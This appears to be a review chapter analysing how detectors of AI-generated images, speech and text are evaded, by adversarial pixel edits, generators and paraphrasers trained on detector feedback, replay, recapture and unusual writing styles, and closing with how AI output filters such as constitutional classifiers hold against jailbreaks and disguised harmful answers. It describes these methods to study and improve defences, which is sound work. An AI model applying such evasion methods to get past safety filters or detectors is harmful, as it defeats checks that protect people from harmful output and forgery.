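The survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) describes classifiers that are nearly perfect on images from the generator they were trained on but poor on images from others. A detector trained on images from GANs often misses those from diffusion models. Retraining it on diffusion images doesn't make it generalize to GANs, or even to other diffusion models.

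Training adjusts a detector until it separates the real and fake examples it is given, and the most conspicuous trace in the fakes may be peculiar to one generator. Once the detector can separate the examples using that trace, training has few errors left to correct, so the detector may never learn the subtler traces that other generators share.

Speech detectors have the same weakness. Fifty-three teams took part in ASVspoof 5, the latest in a series of public contests in detecting synthetic speech. Four of the leading teams later tested their systems on data from earlier contests and on internet recordings of celebrities and politicians. The systems had equal error rates of 3.3% to 4.3% on a sample of the contest's own data. In 19 of the 20 tests on other data, the rate was above 10%, and the highest was 27%.

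Fakes from an old generator can be harder to detect than fakes from a new one. For teams that could train only on the contest's data, the hardest fakes to detect came from an older system that joins fragments of recorded speech. Fakes from two recent voice-cloning systems were much easier to detect. The joined fragments are real recordings, so they may lack the traces that a neural synthesiser leaves.

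The equal error rates also assume that the operator knows the best threshold. When Wang and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance, the system that best separated real from fake speech, among those allowed to use outside data, gave every recording the same verdict because its scores were on the wrong scale. A simple conversion of the scores largely solved this, but someone who had installed the system without checking it would have either accepted every fake or rejected every real caller.

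In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested image detectors on fakes that people had circulated. They collected 600 pictures made or edited with AI, many of which had served as false evidence about public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Reviewers confirmed each fake using evidence such as its creator's admission or the original photograph.

The team tested 24 detectors. Ten were specialised image classifiers, six were language models adapted to examine images for signs of forgery, and eight were general-purpose AI models that received the picture and a question about it. The table shows five of the 24. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of photographs accepted as real, so guessing gives 50%.

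| Detector | Balanced accuracy, average of eight earlier benchmarks | Balanced accuracy, circulating fakes | Fakes caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 (image classifier) | 95.0% | 60.6% | 22.8% | 1.7% |
| OmniAID (image classifier) | 91.0% | 62.5% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| B-Free (image classifier) | 86.9% | 66.6% | 36.3% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol (general-purpose) | – | 69.4% | 40.5% | 1.7% |
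| Gemini-3.8-Flash (general-purpose) | – | 79.2% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

PE-518 performed best of the ten image classifiers on earlier benchmarks, but it missed 77% of these fakes. A different threshold wouldn't have restored its earlier performance, because the AUC of all ten classifiers also fell by 7 to 45 percentage points. Yu and colleagues didn't look specifically for fakes made to evade detectors, so realism, small edits and the damage from repeated sharing probably account for most of the misses.

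Edits are especially hard to detect because most of the picture is still what the camera recorded. The team had the originals of 20 edited pictures, and for 17 of them, most of the detectors accepted both versions. In one case, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a storefront and submitted the result as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 detectors accepted that original and rejected the edit.

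The general-purpose models did best partly because they use context. One rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, citing irregular letters and the fact that the sign had survived the wildfire. The models also read watermarks and captions. On 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim, the models' average catch rate fell by 45 percentage points. Context therefore helps against careless forgers, but a forger can remove these clues by changing the caption or cropping the image.

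This collection includes only fakes that someone exposed or that their creators disclosed. It therefore lacks fakes that have fooled everyone so far, and detectors might do even worse on those.

### Edits calculated to fool a detector

A forger with access to a detector can edit fakes to evade it, even if it was trained on images from the same generator. Carlini and Farid used an image detector's gradients to get half of the fakes accepted by flipping the lowest-order bit in only 1% of the pixels. Fooling a similar network that classifies objects takes edits at least ten times larger. This difference would make sense if the detector relies on faint traces, which faint edits can cancel.

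They also found that a forger doesn't need to calculate a new edit for every picture. Pasting one patch of noise, covering 1% of the image, onto the fakes reduced the detector's AUC from 0.97 to 0.085. In another attack, they searched for a single setting of the generator's internal controls that would make its output pass as real without further editing. The AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.17, and the generated faces looked as realistic as before.

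Newer detectors have also failed against attackers with full access. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) tested three detectors that rebuild the picture with a diffusion model, each on output from four generators. As in Aczel and colleagues' experiments, the detectors had trained on pictures from the generator they faced, and they were reliable on unaltered pictures. But an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255 cut their accuracy to nearly 0% for all four generators. The single-bit attack on the 2020 detector allowed changes of only one step, so the newer detectors may be somewhat sturdier.

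*Malafide* (2023) describes an attack that filters fake speech, replacing each audio sample with a weighted sum of nearby samples. The attacker chooses the weights to fool a detector. The tests used a system that checks both whether speech is genuine and whether it comes from the right person. When the attacker had full access to the detector, the attack raised the system's equal error rate to 11.2% with one detector, 7.0% with another and 1.6% with a third, which had first been trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech (self-supervised learning).

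Longer filters damaged the speech so badly that the system no longer recognised the target's voice. The second check therefore limited how much the forger could distort the speech to pass the first. A forger who only wants to sound human, not like a particular person, can distort it more.

ASVspoof 5 tested how well such attacks work on detectors that the attacker has never seen. Seven of the 16 attacks in its evaluation data targeted the detector, the speaker-recognition system or both. Wang (2026) reports that the database's attacks were tuned to varying degrees using surrogate detectors. The Malafide filter made fakes substantially harder to catch for teams restricted to the contest's training data. Teams that could use pretrained speech models did much better, and the gap between adversarial and ordinary attacks was smaller for them, though it didn't disappear. The attackers couldn't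 query the teams' systems, so the results are evidence that pretrained models resist transferred attacks, but they are little evidence of how well those models resist an attacker who has the model.

### Generators trained against a detector

An edit made to fool one detector may exploit that detector's quirks, while training the generator to evade detectors could remove traces that many of them use. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator this way in *RealGen*, aiming to make its pictures more realistic.

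The team started from FLUX.1-dev, a publicly available diffusion model, and had two detectors score its pictures. Forensic-Chat checks for visible flaws such as greasy-looking skin, and OmniAID checks for traces that people can't see. A third score measured how well each picture matched the prompt. The team then trained the generator on these scores by reinforcement learning, without using the detectors' gradients, much as David and Gervais did with text. The team also trained a language model to rewrite prompts, and it learned to add requests for imperfections and phrases such as "shot on iPhone".

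Ye and colleagues then measured how real four detectors considered the pictures, on average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Detector | Used in training? | Original generator | Trained generator | Trained generator with rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat | Yes | 40.9 | 70.6 | 80.8 |
| OmniAID | Yes | 21.3 | 37.9 | 47.2 |
| Effort | No | 14.9 | 31.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5 with instructions | No | 43.0 | 92.8 | 96.7 |

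These are average scores, not evasion rates, which would depend on a threshold. But the gain on Effort, which was not used in training, was about as large as the gain on OmniAID. By contrast, the radio spoofer of Karunaratne and colleagues lost much of its success when the detector's design changed. The training seems to have removed flaws that several detectors rely on, although some of the transfer may come from similarities between the detectors.

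When AI judges compared these images with real photographs for visible realism, they picked the generated image about half the time, up from 13% for the original generator. The invisible traces were harder to remove. Even after the generator was trained against OmniAID's scores, its images still averaged below 50 on that detector. By contrast, the edits in *Fragile Reconstruction* defeated their detectors almost completely. Those edits used gradients and were tailored to each image, while a generator has to learn changes that work for every prompt.

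A defender can use the same kind of training. Cao and colleagues think that detectors generalise badly because ordinary sampling shows them only a small part of what a generator can produce. To find the rest, they used a detector's gradients to adjust the image generator Stable Diffusion so that its pictures would pass as real. A penalty kept the pictures close to what the original model would have made from the same noise and prompt. They then added the new fakes to the detector's training data.

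The detector's average balanced accuracy rose by 14.6 percentage points on seven benchmarks, which include many unfamiliar generators. A second, stronger detector gained 6.5 points. Two more rounds of the whole procedure added only 1.3 and 0.7 points for the first detector, and Cao and colleagues conclude that one round finds most of the important gaps.

This is good evidence that hard fakes make better training data, but the benchmarks contain only ordinary fakes, none from a generator trained against the improved detector. The small gains in later rounds therefore don't show whether the detector has become hard to fool or whether a new generator could fool it as easily as before.

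Retraining also takes time, and Carlini and Farid argue that which side has the advantage depends on how much time the defender has. A fact-checking organisation that examines old news photographs can wait until it knows how forgers worked, but a social network can't, because most people who see a post do so within hours. Carlini and Farid add that a forger often doesn't need one particular picture. If a detector catches 90% of fake portraits, someone who wants a face for a false profile has to upload an average of ten different ones to get one past it.

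### Speech through a loudspeaker

A forger can also weaken a generator's traces without knowing anything about the detector, just by compressing the fake. Of the codecs in ASVspoof 5, the neural codec Encodec caused the most errors, with or without additional MP3 compression. Playing a fake aloud and recording it again alters it more drastically.

To measure how replaying speech affects detection, Müller and colleagues played genuine speech and fakes from four speech synthesisers, in six languages, and recorded 132.5 hours of sound using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. All six publicly available detectors did worse on the recordings than on the original files. They then retrained the best detector on five different collections. The most successful version had an equal error rate of 4.7% on the original files and 18.2% on the recordings.

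| Source of the speech | Classified correctly, original file | Classified correctly, re-recorded | Re-recorded, after the detector trained on echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | 82.6% | 40.7% | 56.9% |
| VITS | 82.2% | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| XTTS v1.1 | 100% | 66.3% | 76.2% |
| XTTS v2 | 100% | 59.4% | 73.6% |
| Genuine speakers | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.6% |

Almost all of the new errors were fakes that passed as genuine. The detector apparently classifies speech as genuine unless it detects signs of synthesis, so damage to the signal helps the forger. In the radio experiments, a bad channel usually hurt the forger instead, because the authenticator required a particular fingerprint and the channel distorted the forger's copy of it.

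When Müller and colleagues added noise to the original files instead of re-recording them, accuracy on each synthesiser changed by no more than about 3 percentage points, so background noise doesn't explain the result. Re-recording in a room also adds echoes, which overlap with later sound, so each recorded sample is a weighted sum of many earlier ones. The loudspeaker and microphone strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. Together, these effects are the same kind of operation as the Malafide filter, except that nobody has tuned them. They can blur the fine regularities that a synthesiser leaves while keeping the words and the voice clear.

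The team measured the echoes of each setup and applied them to the detector's training data. The equal error rate fell from 18.2% to 11% on the recordings and to 2.2% on the original files. The echoes came from the same collection of setups as the test recordings, so a defender who doesn't know the room and loudspeaker would probably gain less.

Playing fake speech through a loudspeaker and re-recording it can erase the generator's traces. However, Müller and colleagues note that calculated edits, such as those in the previous sections, often don't survive this process unless the attacker uses special techniques.

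Replay also leaves its own traces. *Towards Vulnerability Analysis of Voice-Driven Interfaces and Countermeasures for Replay Attacks* (Malik, Malik and Baumann, 2019) models replay as a nonlinear distortion, in which the recorded sound isn't simply proportional to the original, and detects it with a statistical test. *Detecting Replay Attacks Using Multi-Channel Audio* (2020) proposes a neural network that compares the signals from several microphones, because their spatial information helps distinguish a replay from live speech. Many voice assistants already have several microphones.

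Signs of loudspeaker playback would have been useless for detecting fakes in Müller and colleagues' test, because the team re-recorded the genuine speech too. If a smart speaker's owner always speaks to it live, the device can reject any command that shows these signs, without determining whether the voice was synthetic. A journalist who receives a recording of a speech can't apply this rule, since someone may have recorded the genuine speech from a television.

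### Photographs of screens

Photographing a picture on a screen damages its traces in a similar way. The lens blurs neighbouring pixels together, and the camera's sensor samples the result on a grid that doesn't line up with the original pixels. A pattern that repeated every few pixels may then disappear, although a person still sees the same scene.

*Simplicity Prevails* (2026) tested detectors on pictures that had been photographed again from a screen or a print. Two specialised detectors caught fewer than 1% of the fakes, and another, DDA, which had been among the more robust, caught 29.8%. A simple classifier built on MetaCLIP2, a large general-purpose vision model, was still about 72% accurate. It probably relies more on shapes and content, which survive a second photograph. Another vision model, which depends on fine detail, fell to 54.8% accuracy. So a detector can be made less sensitive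 to recapture by using less of the detail that Aczel and colleagues found so informative in large pictures.

The second photograph also adds traces. A screen is a grid of small lights, and where this grid nearly matches the sensor's grid, the photograph shows wavy bands called moiré. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) describes a phone-based detector that learned to recognise recaptured images from these bands and from faint remains of the screen's grid. On 225 original and 225 recaptured images, taken with several phones and types of screen, it missed two recaptures and wrongly flagged four originals.

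The miss rate of 0.9% (two in 225) applies to someone who photographs a screen without trying to hide it. Both misses occurred under conditions that happened to produce very little moiré, and a forger who can take many photographs and submit the best one needs only one success. The false positives came from problems such as motion blur, reflections and heavy compression, which are common in pictures that people share.

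The detector also detects only whether a picture is a photograph of a screen, not whether it is fake. An insurer that asks a customer to photograph a damaged car can reject any photograph of a screen. But people on a social network often photograph screens for harmless reasons, and a recaptured holiday photograph shows the same moiré as a recaptured fake.

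## Can text detectors catch language models trained to evade them?

A forger can slightly alter every pixel of a picture without anyone noticing. Changes to text are harder to hide, because even the smallest one produces a different character. Evading a text detector therefore usually means rewording the text, and the new wording has to keep the meaning to be useful.

### How detectors score a text

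Most commercial text detectors are classifiers that developers build by further training an existing language model on texts labelled as human-written or machine-written. Researchers often start from RoBERTa, a 2019 model that is small by current standards. The classifier can use any difference between the two sets of texts, such as vocabulary or sentence structure, and its developers may not know which ones it uses.

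Likelihood-based detectors don't need labelled examples. They use a language model to calculate the probability of each token in a text. Machine text tends to consist of high-probability tokens, so the detectors treat predictable text as suspicious. But text about some subjects is more predictable than text about others. Binoculars corrects for this by using two language models and comparing how surprising the text is with how surprising it should be, given the models' predictions.

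Some evasion methods swap letters for lookalikes from other alphabets, which a detector can undo by converting them back. Others replace single words, paraphrase whole passages, translate a text into another language and back, or have the model write in a different style from the start. None of these methods requires information about the detector. A forger with access to the detector's scores can also use them to choose which of several versions is most likely to evade it, or to train a generator, as David and Gervais did for *AuthorMist*. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) cites work on methods that use detector scores going back to 2024.

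### Training on a detector's feedback

Gradients are harder to use on text than on pictures. A language model outputs probabilities and then picks one token, and the picking step has no gradient. *GradEscape* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this step by giving the detector a blend of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A small change in the probabilities makes a small change in the blend, so the gradient can pass from the detector back to the model that rewrites the text. The training rewards a "human" verdict and penalises departures from the original wording and meaning. The rewriting model had only 139 million parameters, but it evaded detection more often than an 11-billion-parameter paraphraser that hadn't trained on a detector, when both had to stay equally close to the original wording.

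This attack requires access to the detector's internals, so Meng and colleagues also tested an attacker who can only submit texts and see the verdicts. The attacker submits 2,000 texts, half of them written by humans, and trains a surrogate detector on the texts and verdicts. A rewriting model trained against the surrogate was about 90% as effective as one trained with full knowledge of the detector. After those 2,000 queries, GradEscape can rewrite any number of texts without contacting the detector again, whereas an earlier method that replaces single words needed 500 to 700 queries for every text.

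The attack also worked on two commercial detectors, Sapling and Scribbr. For each one, the team chose two collections of texts on which the detector performed relatively well, missing at most 2.6% of machine texts. After rewriting, 45% and 58% of the machine texts evaded Sapling, and 79% and 66% evaded Scribbr. Querying Sapling cost about $10 per collection. The attack worked better against Scribbr than against Sapling, even though the team could not determine what kind of model Scribbr used. Scribbr has since adopted stronger detectors.

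*StealthRL* trained a paraphraser by reinforcement learning on two detectors' scores, then tested whether it also evaded two detectors not used in training. The paraphraser produced one paraphrase of each text.

| Detector | Used in training? | Catch rate, original machine text | Catch rate, ordinary paraphrase | Catch rate, StealthRL | AUC, original → StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Yes | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% | 0.81 → 0.69 |
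| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% | 0.66 → 0.09 |
| Binoculars | No | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% | 0.71 → 0.06 |
| MAGE | No | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% | 0.98 → 0.89 |

The catch rates are measured with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, as a cautious operator would set it. At that threshold, MAGE missed 91% of the paraphrases, although its AUC after the attack was still 0.89.

Binoculars' AUC of 0.06 is far below chance, although *StealthRL* describes it as close to random. Binoculars scored almost every paraphrase as more human than actual human writing. Paraphrasing had raised the texts' perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model) from 27 to 149. A defender who also flagged texts with unusually high perplexity could therefore have caught many of the paraphrases, at least until the attacker adapted.

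Three of these detectors were weak before the attack, catching fewer than 40% of unaltered machine texts, so the results are weak evidence about the best current ones. The paraphrases also often failed to preserve the meaning. On an automatic test of whether the original and the paraphrase imply each other, the paraphrases scored 0.32, against 0.97 for ordinary ones. The training reward gave evasion ten times the weight of similarity in meaning, so the model could increase its reward by sacrificing meaning. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* notes that such methods usually combine the two goals into a single number, which makes this trade possible.

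SHADE, the small language model from section 1 that trained against a surrogate, also wrote worse after learning to evade detection. According to *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, 65 of its 66 texts evaded the surrogate, compared with one before training. But SHADE could write up to ten versions of each text and use the surrogate to choose one. With a single attempt, 39 texts evaded it. SHADE's texts were about a third shorter than the original model's, easier to read and more repetitive, with a less varied vocabulary. The model had apparently learned a simple style that evaded this detector, rather than learning to write more like a person. In the competition, against detectors it had not trained on, its two entries came sixth and seventh.

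### Thirteen detectors of AI peer reviews

In *PeerReveal*, Li, Duarte and Li (2026) ran a broader test on reviews of scientific papers. They trained three language models with 9 billion parameters each: one for machine learning, one for the journal *Nature Communications*, and one for psychology and social science papers from the journal *PeerJ*. The reward combined the scores of four detectors, and a review earned it only if it passed a quality check. They then tested the models on 13 frozen detectors, setting each detector's threshold on human reviews. The table shows six of these detectors.

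| Detector | Evasion rate before training, 1% false positives | Evasion rate after training, 1% false positives | Evasion rate after training, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on ordinary reviews | 12.9% | 43.9% | 30.0% |
| RoBERTa, also trained on evasive reviews | 0.9% | 42.9% | 42.6% |
| PeerReveal, trained on ordinary reviews | 55.3% | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| PeerReveal, also trained on evasive reviews | 6.3% | 72.3% | 48.8% |
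| EditLens | 59.8% | 88.5% | 40.6% |
| RADAR | 98.8% | 100% | 78.6% |

PeerReveal, the team's own detector, compares a review's claims with those in AI-written reviews of the same paper. EditLens estimates how heavily an AI has edited a text. At a 5% false positive rate, its developers' approach missed only one in 333 of the untrained models' reviews, but it missed 41% of the trained models' reviews, even though it wasn't used in their training.

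At a 1% false positive rate, the best of the 13 detectors missed 42.9% of the reviews overall. By field, it missed 63% of the machine learning reviews, 4% of those for *Nature Communications* and none of those for *PeerJ*. Two thirds of the reviews were about machine learning, so the overall rate mostly reflects that field. Something other than the field may explain the difference, because in some tests the model that wrote the machine learning reviews could also use sentence templates from human reviews, or other reviews of the same paper.

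The "evasive reviews" in the table came from the models trained to evade detection, so a defender could respond by training on them. Doing so helped PeerReveal considerably, but it hardly helped RoBERTa at a 1% false positive rate and made it worse at 5%. It did help both detectors on a separate collection of machine reviews written in many other ways, raising RoBERTa's catch rate from 50% to 73%. Cao and colleagues' image detector also improved on ordinary fakes after training on evasive ones. Such training evidently teaches a detector something general about machine text, but the detector may still miss text from the generator that supplied the examples.

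The results may still be too favourable to PeerReveal. An early version supplied the rewards during training, so the 72.3% measures how well evasion transfers to the finished detector. A forger who trained against the finished version could probably do better. Li and colleagues suggest alternating between retraining the generators and the detector, but ran only one such round.

### An arms race over several years

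In the Voight-Kampff contest, teams that build text detectors compete against teams that try to fool them. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) dates the contest to 2024. The best team's evasion rate rose from 4.9% in 2024 to 65.4% in 2025. The 2025 winner translated machine text into another language and back and added deliberate imperfections, without training a model.

Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, investigated which attacks still work after a defender has retrained on last year's. They applied the winning method to texts by four language models. A RoBERTa detector trained on the 2025 contest data had an AUC of 0.9994 on ordinary validation texts, but it accepted as human 96% to 99% of the altered texts from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 57% of those from Qwen3.6, an open model. They then retrained a larger RoBERTa on examples of the 2025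 attacks. It accepted at most 2.5%, even though they tested it only on genres it hadn't trained on.

Retraining often succeeds in this way. *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for computer code. GPTZero caught only 10% of code from models that researchers had prompted or tuned to write like people, while a detector trained on such code caught 92%. Those models weren't trained against either detector, though, and GPTZero also wrongly flagged almost half of the human-written code.

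Galat and Rizoiu's figures suggest that retraining made the detector worse at catching unaltered machine text, a problem they don't discuss. They report how much lower the evasion rate was for altered texts than for unaltered texts from the same models. Taken at face value, these differences imply that the retrained detector accepted between half and three quarters of the unaltered texts as human-written. It may have learned to rely on traces of the evasion methods, which unaltered texts lack.

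They next used Claude Opus on 20 topics to try attacks that were not in the retraining data. The most successful attack had Claude write in an early twentieth-century literary style.

| Attack | Evasion rate, retrained detector | Evasion rate, retrained with period prose added | Average evasion rate, three detectors trained only on 2025 contest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winning method | 1.5% | 0% | – |
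| Historical register, simple version | 64.0% | 65.7% | 5% |
| Historical register, refined version | 79.8% | 84.6% | 19% |
| Imitation of W. G. Sebald | 74.9% | 79.8% | 9% |
| Imitation of Jorge Luis Borges | 3.0% | 9.5% | 37% |
| Stripped-down language | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Imitation of the detector's own human examples | 0.6% | 0% | – |

Galat and Rizoiu tried to counter the refined attack by adding about 1,000 passages from old books to the detector's human examples. They had predicted that the attack's evasion rate would fall to 20% or less, but it rose to 84.6%. The added passages were human examples of the period style, and the training data had no machine examples of it, so the detector could reduce its training errors by treating the style as a sign of a human author.

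Galat and Rizoiu did not test detectors that were also retrained on Claude's period prose, labelled as machine text. The historical register therefore evaded detectors retrained only on other attacks, and it may be as easy to stop as the 2025 method once a defender has examples of it. Galat and Rizoiu have released their prompts and detectors so that defenders can test this.

Retraining a detector on one model's texts may improve detection mainly for that model. Meng and colleagues retrained a detector on 200 texts from one of their rewriting models, which cut that model's evasion rate to 11%. A second rewriting model, trained by the same method but with different random choices, evaded the retrained detector 71% of the time.

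### Why leaving the training range beat imitation

Galat and Rizoiu tried a more direct approach. For each topic, they gave Claude five human-written passages from the detector's training data and had it match their style. They expected at least 85% of the results to pass as human, but almost none did.

The ideal detector in section 2 uses the true rates at which people and the generator each produce a given text. A trained detector has to estimate these rates from examples. It has many examples of ordinary contest texts by both people and machines, so it can learn small differences between them. The detector is most accurate on machine texts that imitate the human examples, and a few patterns typical of the generator are enough to identify them.

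If the training data contains no human or machine texts in a given style, nothing in training corrects the detector's scores for that style. The scores then depend on how the network happens to extrapolate, and the detector may confidently label a machine-written text "human". But an attacker still has to find an unfamiliar style that the detector happens to score as human. The retrained detector rejected all of the stripped-down texts, although it hadn't been trained on those either.

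*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) reports that features tied to particular generators separated a detector's training data well but never appeared in a new domain. For the Voight-Kampff contest, the paper's team used only features that any genre would have, such as the variety of the vocabulary, although these separated the training data less well.

A generator that matched human writing exactly would evade every detector, but as section 2 explained, a generator can fool a particular detector without matching human writing closely. Claude's period prose is probably further from what people write today than its ordinary prose is, so an ideal detector would catch it more easily. The same may be true of StealthRL's unpredictable paraphrases and SHADE's simplified texts. A defender with the right examples could train a detector to recognize these differences from human writing.

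### What a group of detectors could catch

The last column of the table almost reverses the ranking. The three detectors trained only on contest data rejected most texts in the historical register but accepted nearly all of the stripped-down texts. Suppose an operator used these three together with the retrained detector and flagged a text if any of the four did. An attack's success rate could then be no higher than its lowest rate against any single detector. One of the three accepted only 11% of the refined period texts, and every other attack in the table had a lower success rate than that against at least one detector.

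False positives also accumulate under this rule. If each of the four detectors wrongly flags 1% of human texts, the group wrongly flags between 1% and 4%, depending on how often the detectors make the same mistakes. To guarantee a total of at most 1%, the operator would have to limit each detector to 0.25%, which would let more machine texts through. Galat and Rizoiu measure evasion at a fixed score threshold, not a fixed false positive rate, so nobody can calculate the exact trade-off from their results. They report a false positive rate of up to 4% for one retrained detector on contest texts, but they don't report a rate for people who naturally write in an old-fashioned or clipped style, who would probably receive many of the extra flags.

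An operator could instead average the scores of several detectors. Meng and colleagues tried this with three detectors, and on one collection it only halved the evasion rate. The detectors used different models but the same training data, which Meng and colleagues suspect gave them similar weaknesses. Galat and Rizoiu's detectors were mostly versions of RoBERTa, but they disagreed much more because they had trained on different data. Variety in training data may therefore matter more than variety in models.

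Galat and Rizoiu report one attack that got past both kinds of detector, although they state earlier that no strategy does. They also give two evasion rates for stream-of-consciousness writing against the detector retrained with period prose, which come from different attacks. The first attack used the form on every topic and had an evasion rate of 9%, though the table the paper cites for this figure doesn't contain it. The second also turned each topic into a story told by a witness, and 65% of its 300 texts evaded the detector.

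The second attack also evaded the three detectors trained on contest data 97%, 98% and 100% of the time. The retrained detector caught 35% of the texts, so all four together would have caught at least 35% and at most 40% (35% + 3% + 2% + 0%, with no overlap). The attack would therefore still have evaded the group 60% to 65% of the time.

This attack requires the forger to write a story, which limits its use. On one topic, a music criticism essay, the retrained detector caught all 14 texts, apparently because the argument was still recognizable. A student who has to submit an argument can't hand in a stream-of-consciousness story, and a job application in the prose of 1910 would puzzle its reader. The contest's topics suit such styles unusually well, since many are literary or historical. Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the period texts about as natural as Claude's ordinary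 ones, but less natural than real human writing.

In the 2026 contest, Galat and Rizoiu's entries took the top five places, led by one that relied heavily on the witness stories. The laboratory results predicted the rest of the ranking poorly. Judging by the entries' names, the method that retraining had thoroughly defeated came third, while the refined historical register came only ninth. The contest's detectors had evidently not learned from the previous year, or not in the way that Galat and Rizoiu's detectors had.

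### The best case for defenders

A defender can train a detector and an attacker together from the start, as in a GAN. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) trains a detector called REACT this way. With only 32 training examples, REACT reached an accuracy of 99.5% on a public benchmark, compared with 86.1% for an ordinary RoBERTa. With 128 examples, some other detectors did just as well, so the method mainly seems to help when examples are scarce. The benchmark also didn't include attacks adapted to the finished detector. RADAR, an earlier detector, was trained jointly with a paraphraser, but this didn't prepare it for a new kind of text. In a test by Li and colleagues, it missed 98.8% of the peer reviews their models wrote before any training in evasion.

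Meng and colleagues instead propose removing the attacker's changes. A language model paraphrases every text, human or machine, before the detector reads it, both in training and in use. This gives all texts a similar style, so the detector has to rely on their content. The defence cut most evasion rates to below 20% on one collection of news articles and below 10% on three other collections. However, the false positive rate rose from 15% to 64% on the news articles, and from about 1% to 10% on a collection of answers to questions. The defence blocks GradEscape partly by making gradients hard to compute. The team didn't test it against an attacker that learns from the detector's scores alone, as StealthRL does, and so doesn't need gradients.

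The best commercial detectors do much better than most of those in these experiments. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on 1,992 passages in six everyday genres. Pangram made almost no errors, even on many passages of fewer than 50 words, and mostly withstood the commercial humaniser StealthGPT. An open-source detector based on RoBERTa wrongly flagged up to 78% of human texts.

Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram and GPTZero available in June 2026 on text by language models imitating 99 authors from samples of their writing. Pangram missed 10.1% of the imitations and GPTZero 10.8%, or 6.1% and 8.8% if a "Mixed" verdict counts as a detection. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that both detectors caught almost everything written from simple prompts, and that scientific writing was the hardest genre. Galat and Rizoiu's retrained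 detector also caught most imitations of human examples.

Neither test included a generator trained against the detector being tested. The StealthGPT result also doesn't extend to all humanisers, since Pangram missed more than 96% of humanised rewrites in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. Makers of humanisers can check their output with Pangram and keep changing it until it passes.

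Defenders gain most from judging several documents by the same author, for the reasons given in section 2. Suppose someone submits ten texts, each with a 42.9% chance of evading a detector that has a 1% false positive rate, and the operator acts only if at least two are flagged. If the verdicts are independent, a forger escapes action 0.3% of the time, and an honest author faces it 0.4% of the time. But the verdicts are unlikely to be independent, because a forger who finds a style that the detector accepts can use it for all ten texts, and an honest author whose style the detector mistakes for a machine's may be flagged repeatedly.

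## Do output filters on AI systems hold against hostile users?

A hostile user trying to get past an AI company's output filter is much like a radio spoofer, because both can change something and try again after each rejection. Output filters could fail as badly as the detectors in earlier sections, depending on how far the conditions that helped those attackers also hold for an AI service.

### Which conditions carry over

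Learned spoofing worked best against a frozen detector. An output filter is also frozen between updates, but its operator can monitor incoming attacks and decide when to update it.

The spoofers also needed repeated feedback. Users of an AI service get some, because they see whether an answer arrives, and Karunaratne and colleagues' radio learned from this kind of yes-or-no feedback. But an answer that passes the filter may still be vague or wrong. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of tests by the company that makes the Claude models, points out that someone planning harm could check the instructions only by trying to follow them, which is slow and difficult. Shi and colleagues' simulated spoofer didn't have this problem because it only needed its signal to be accepted.

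A spoofer owns its generator and can retrain it. On a hosted service, however, the company runs the generator, and the user can only write prompts for a model that already refuses many dangerous requests. Someone with a copy of the model could retrain it, but could also just run it without the filter. Filters therefore protect only models the company keeps on its own computers.

The last condition, a target that the generator can reach, is not met here, because a perfect imitation of a harmless answer is useless to the attacker (see section 1). The attacker has to disguise a harmful answer instead.

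### What a disguise costs the attacker

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a model's answers get when an attacker makes it disguise them. They gave Claude Opus 4 difficult multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would score 25%. It normally got 74.2% right, but its score fell to 49% under one kind of disguise and 32.3% under another.

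A novice who receives answers of that quality can't tell which ones to trust. But the two disguises reduced answer quality by very different amounts, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find others that reduce it less. Disguises may also do less damage to a more capable model's answers, although this experiment tested only one model.

### How Anthropic trained its filters

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system with two filters, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's answer. They trained both on artificial examples:

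1. They wrote a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the filters should allow and what they should block. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, and recipes for mustard gas are not.
2. A language model without safety training wrote questions in every category on the list, with harmless and harmful answers.
3. Software translated and reworded these examples and restyled some as known jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A language model also invented new attacks.
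4. The team trained two further language models to classify the results, adding a stock of ordinary harmless text to keep false positives down.

After every token, the output filter updates a score that estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer while the model is still writing it.

A constitution is also quick to change. If a new danger appears, the developers can add a rule and generate new training examples, whereas a radio defender has to record more signals.

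### Attack success with and without the filters

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system. The first was a strict prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second covered only chemical weapons and was designed to be practical.

| | Prototype | Practical version |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the attack prompts | Outside testers | Generated automatically |
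| Attack success with the model's safety training alone | 14% | 86% |
| Attack success with both filters | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Effect on ordinary users | Refused about 44% of traffic | Refused an extra 0.38% of traffic |
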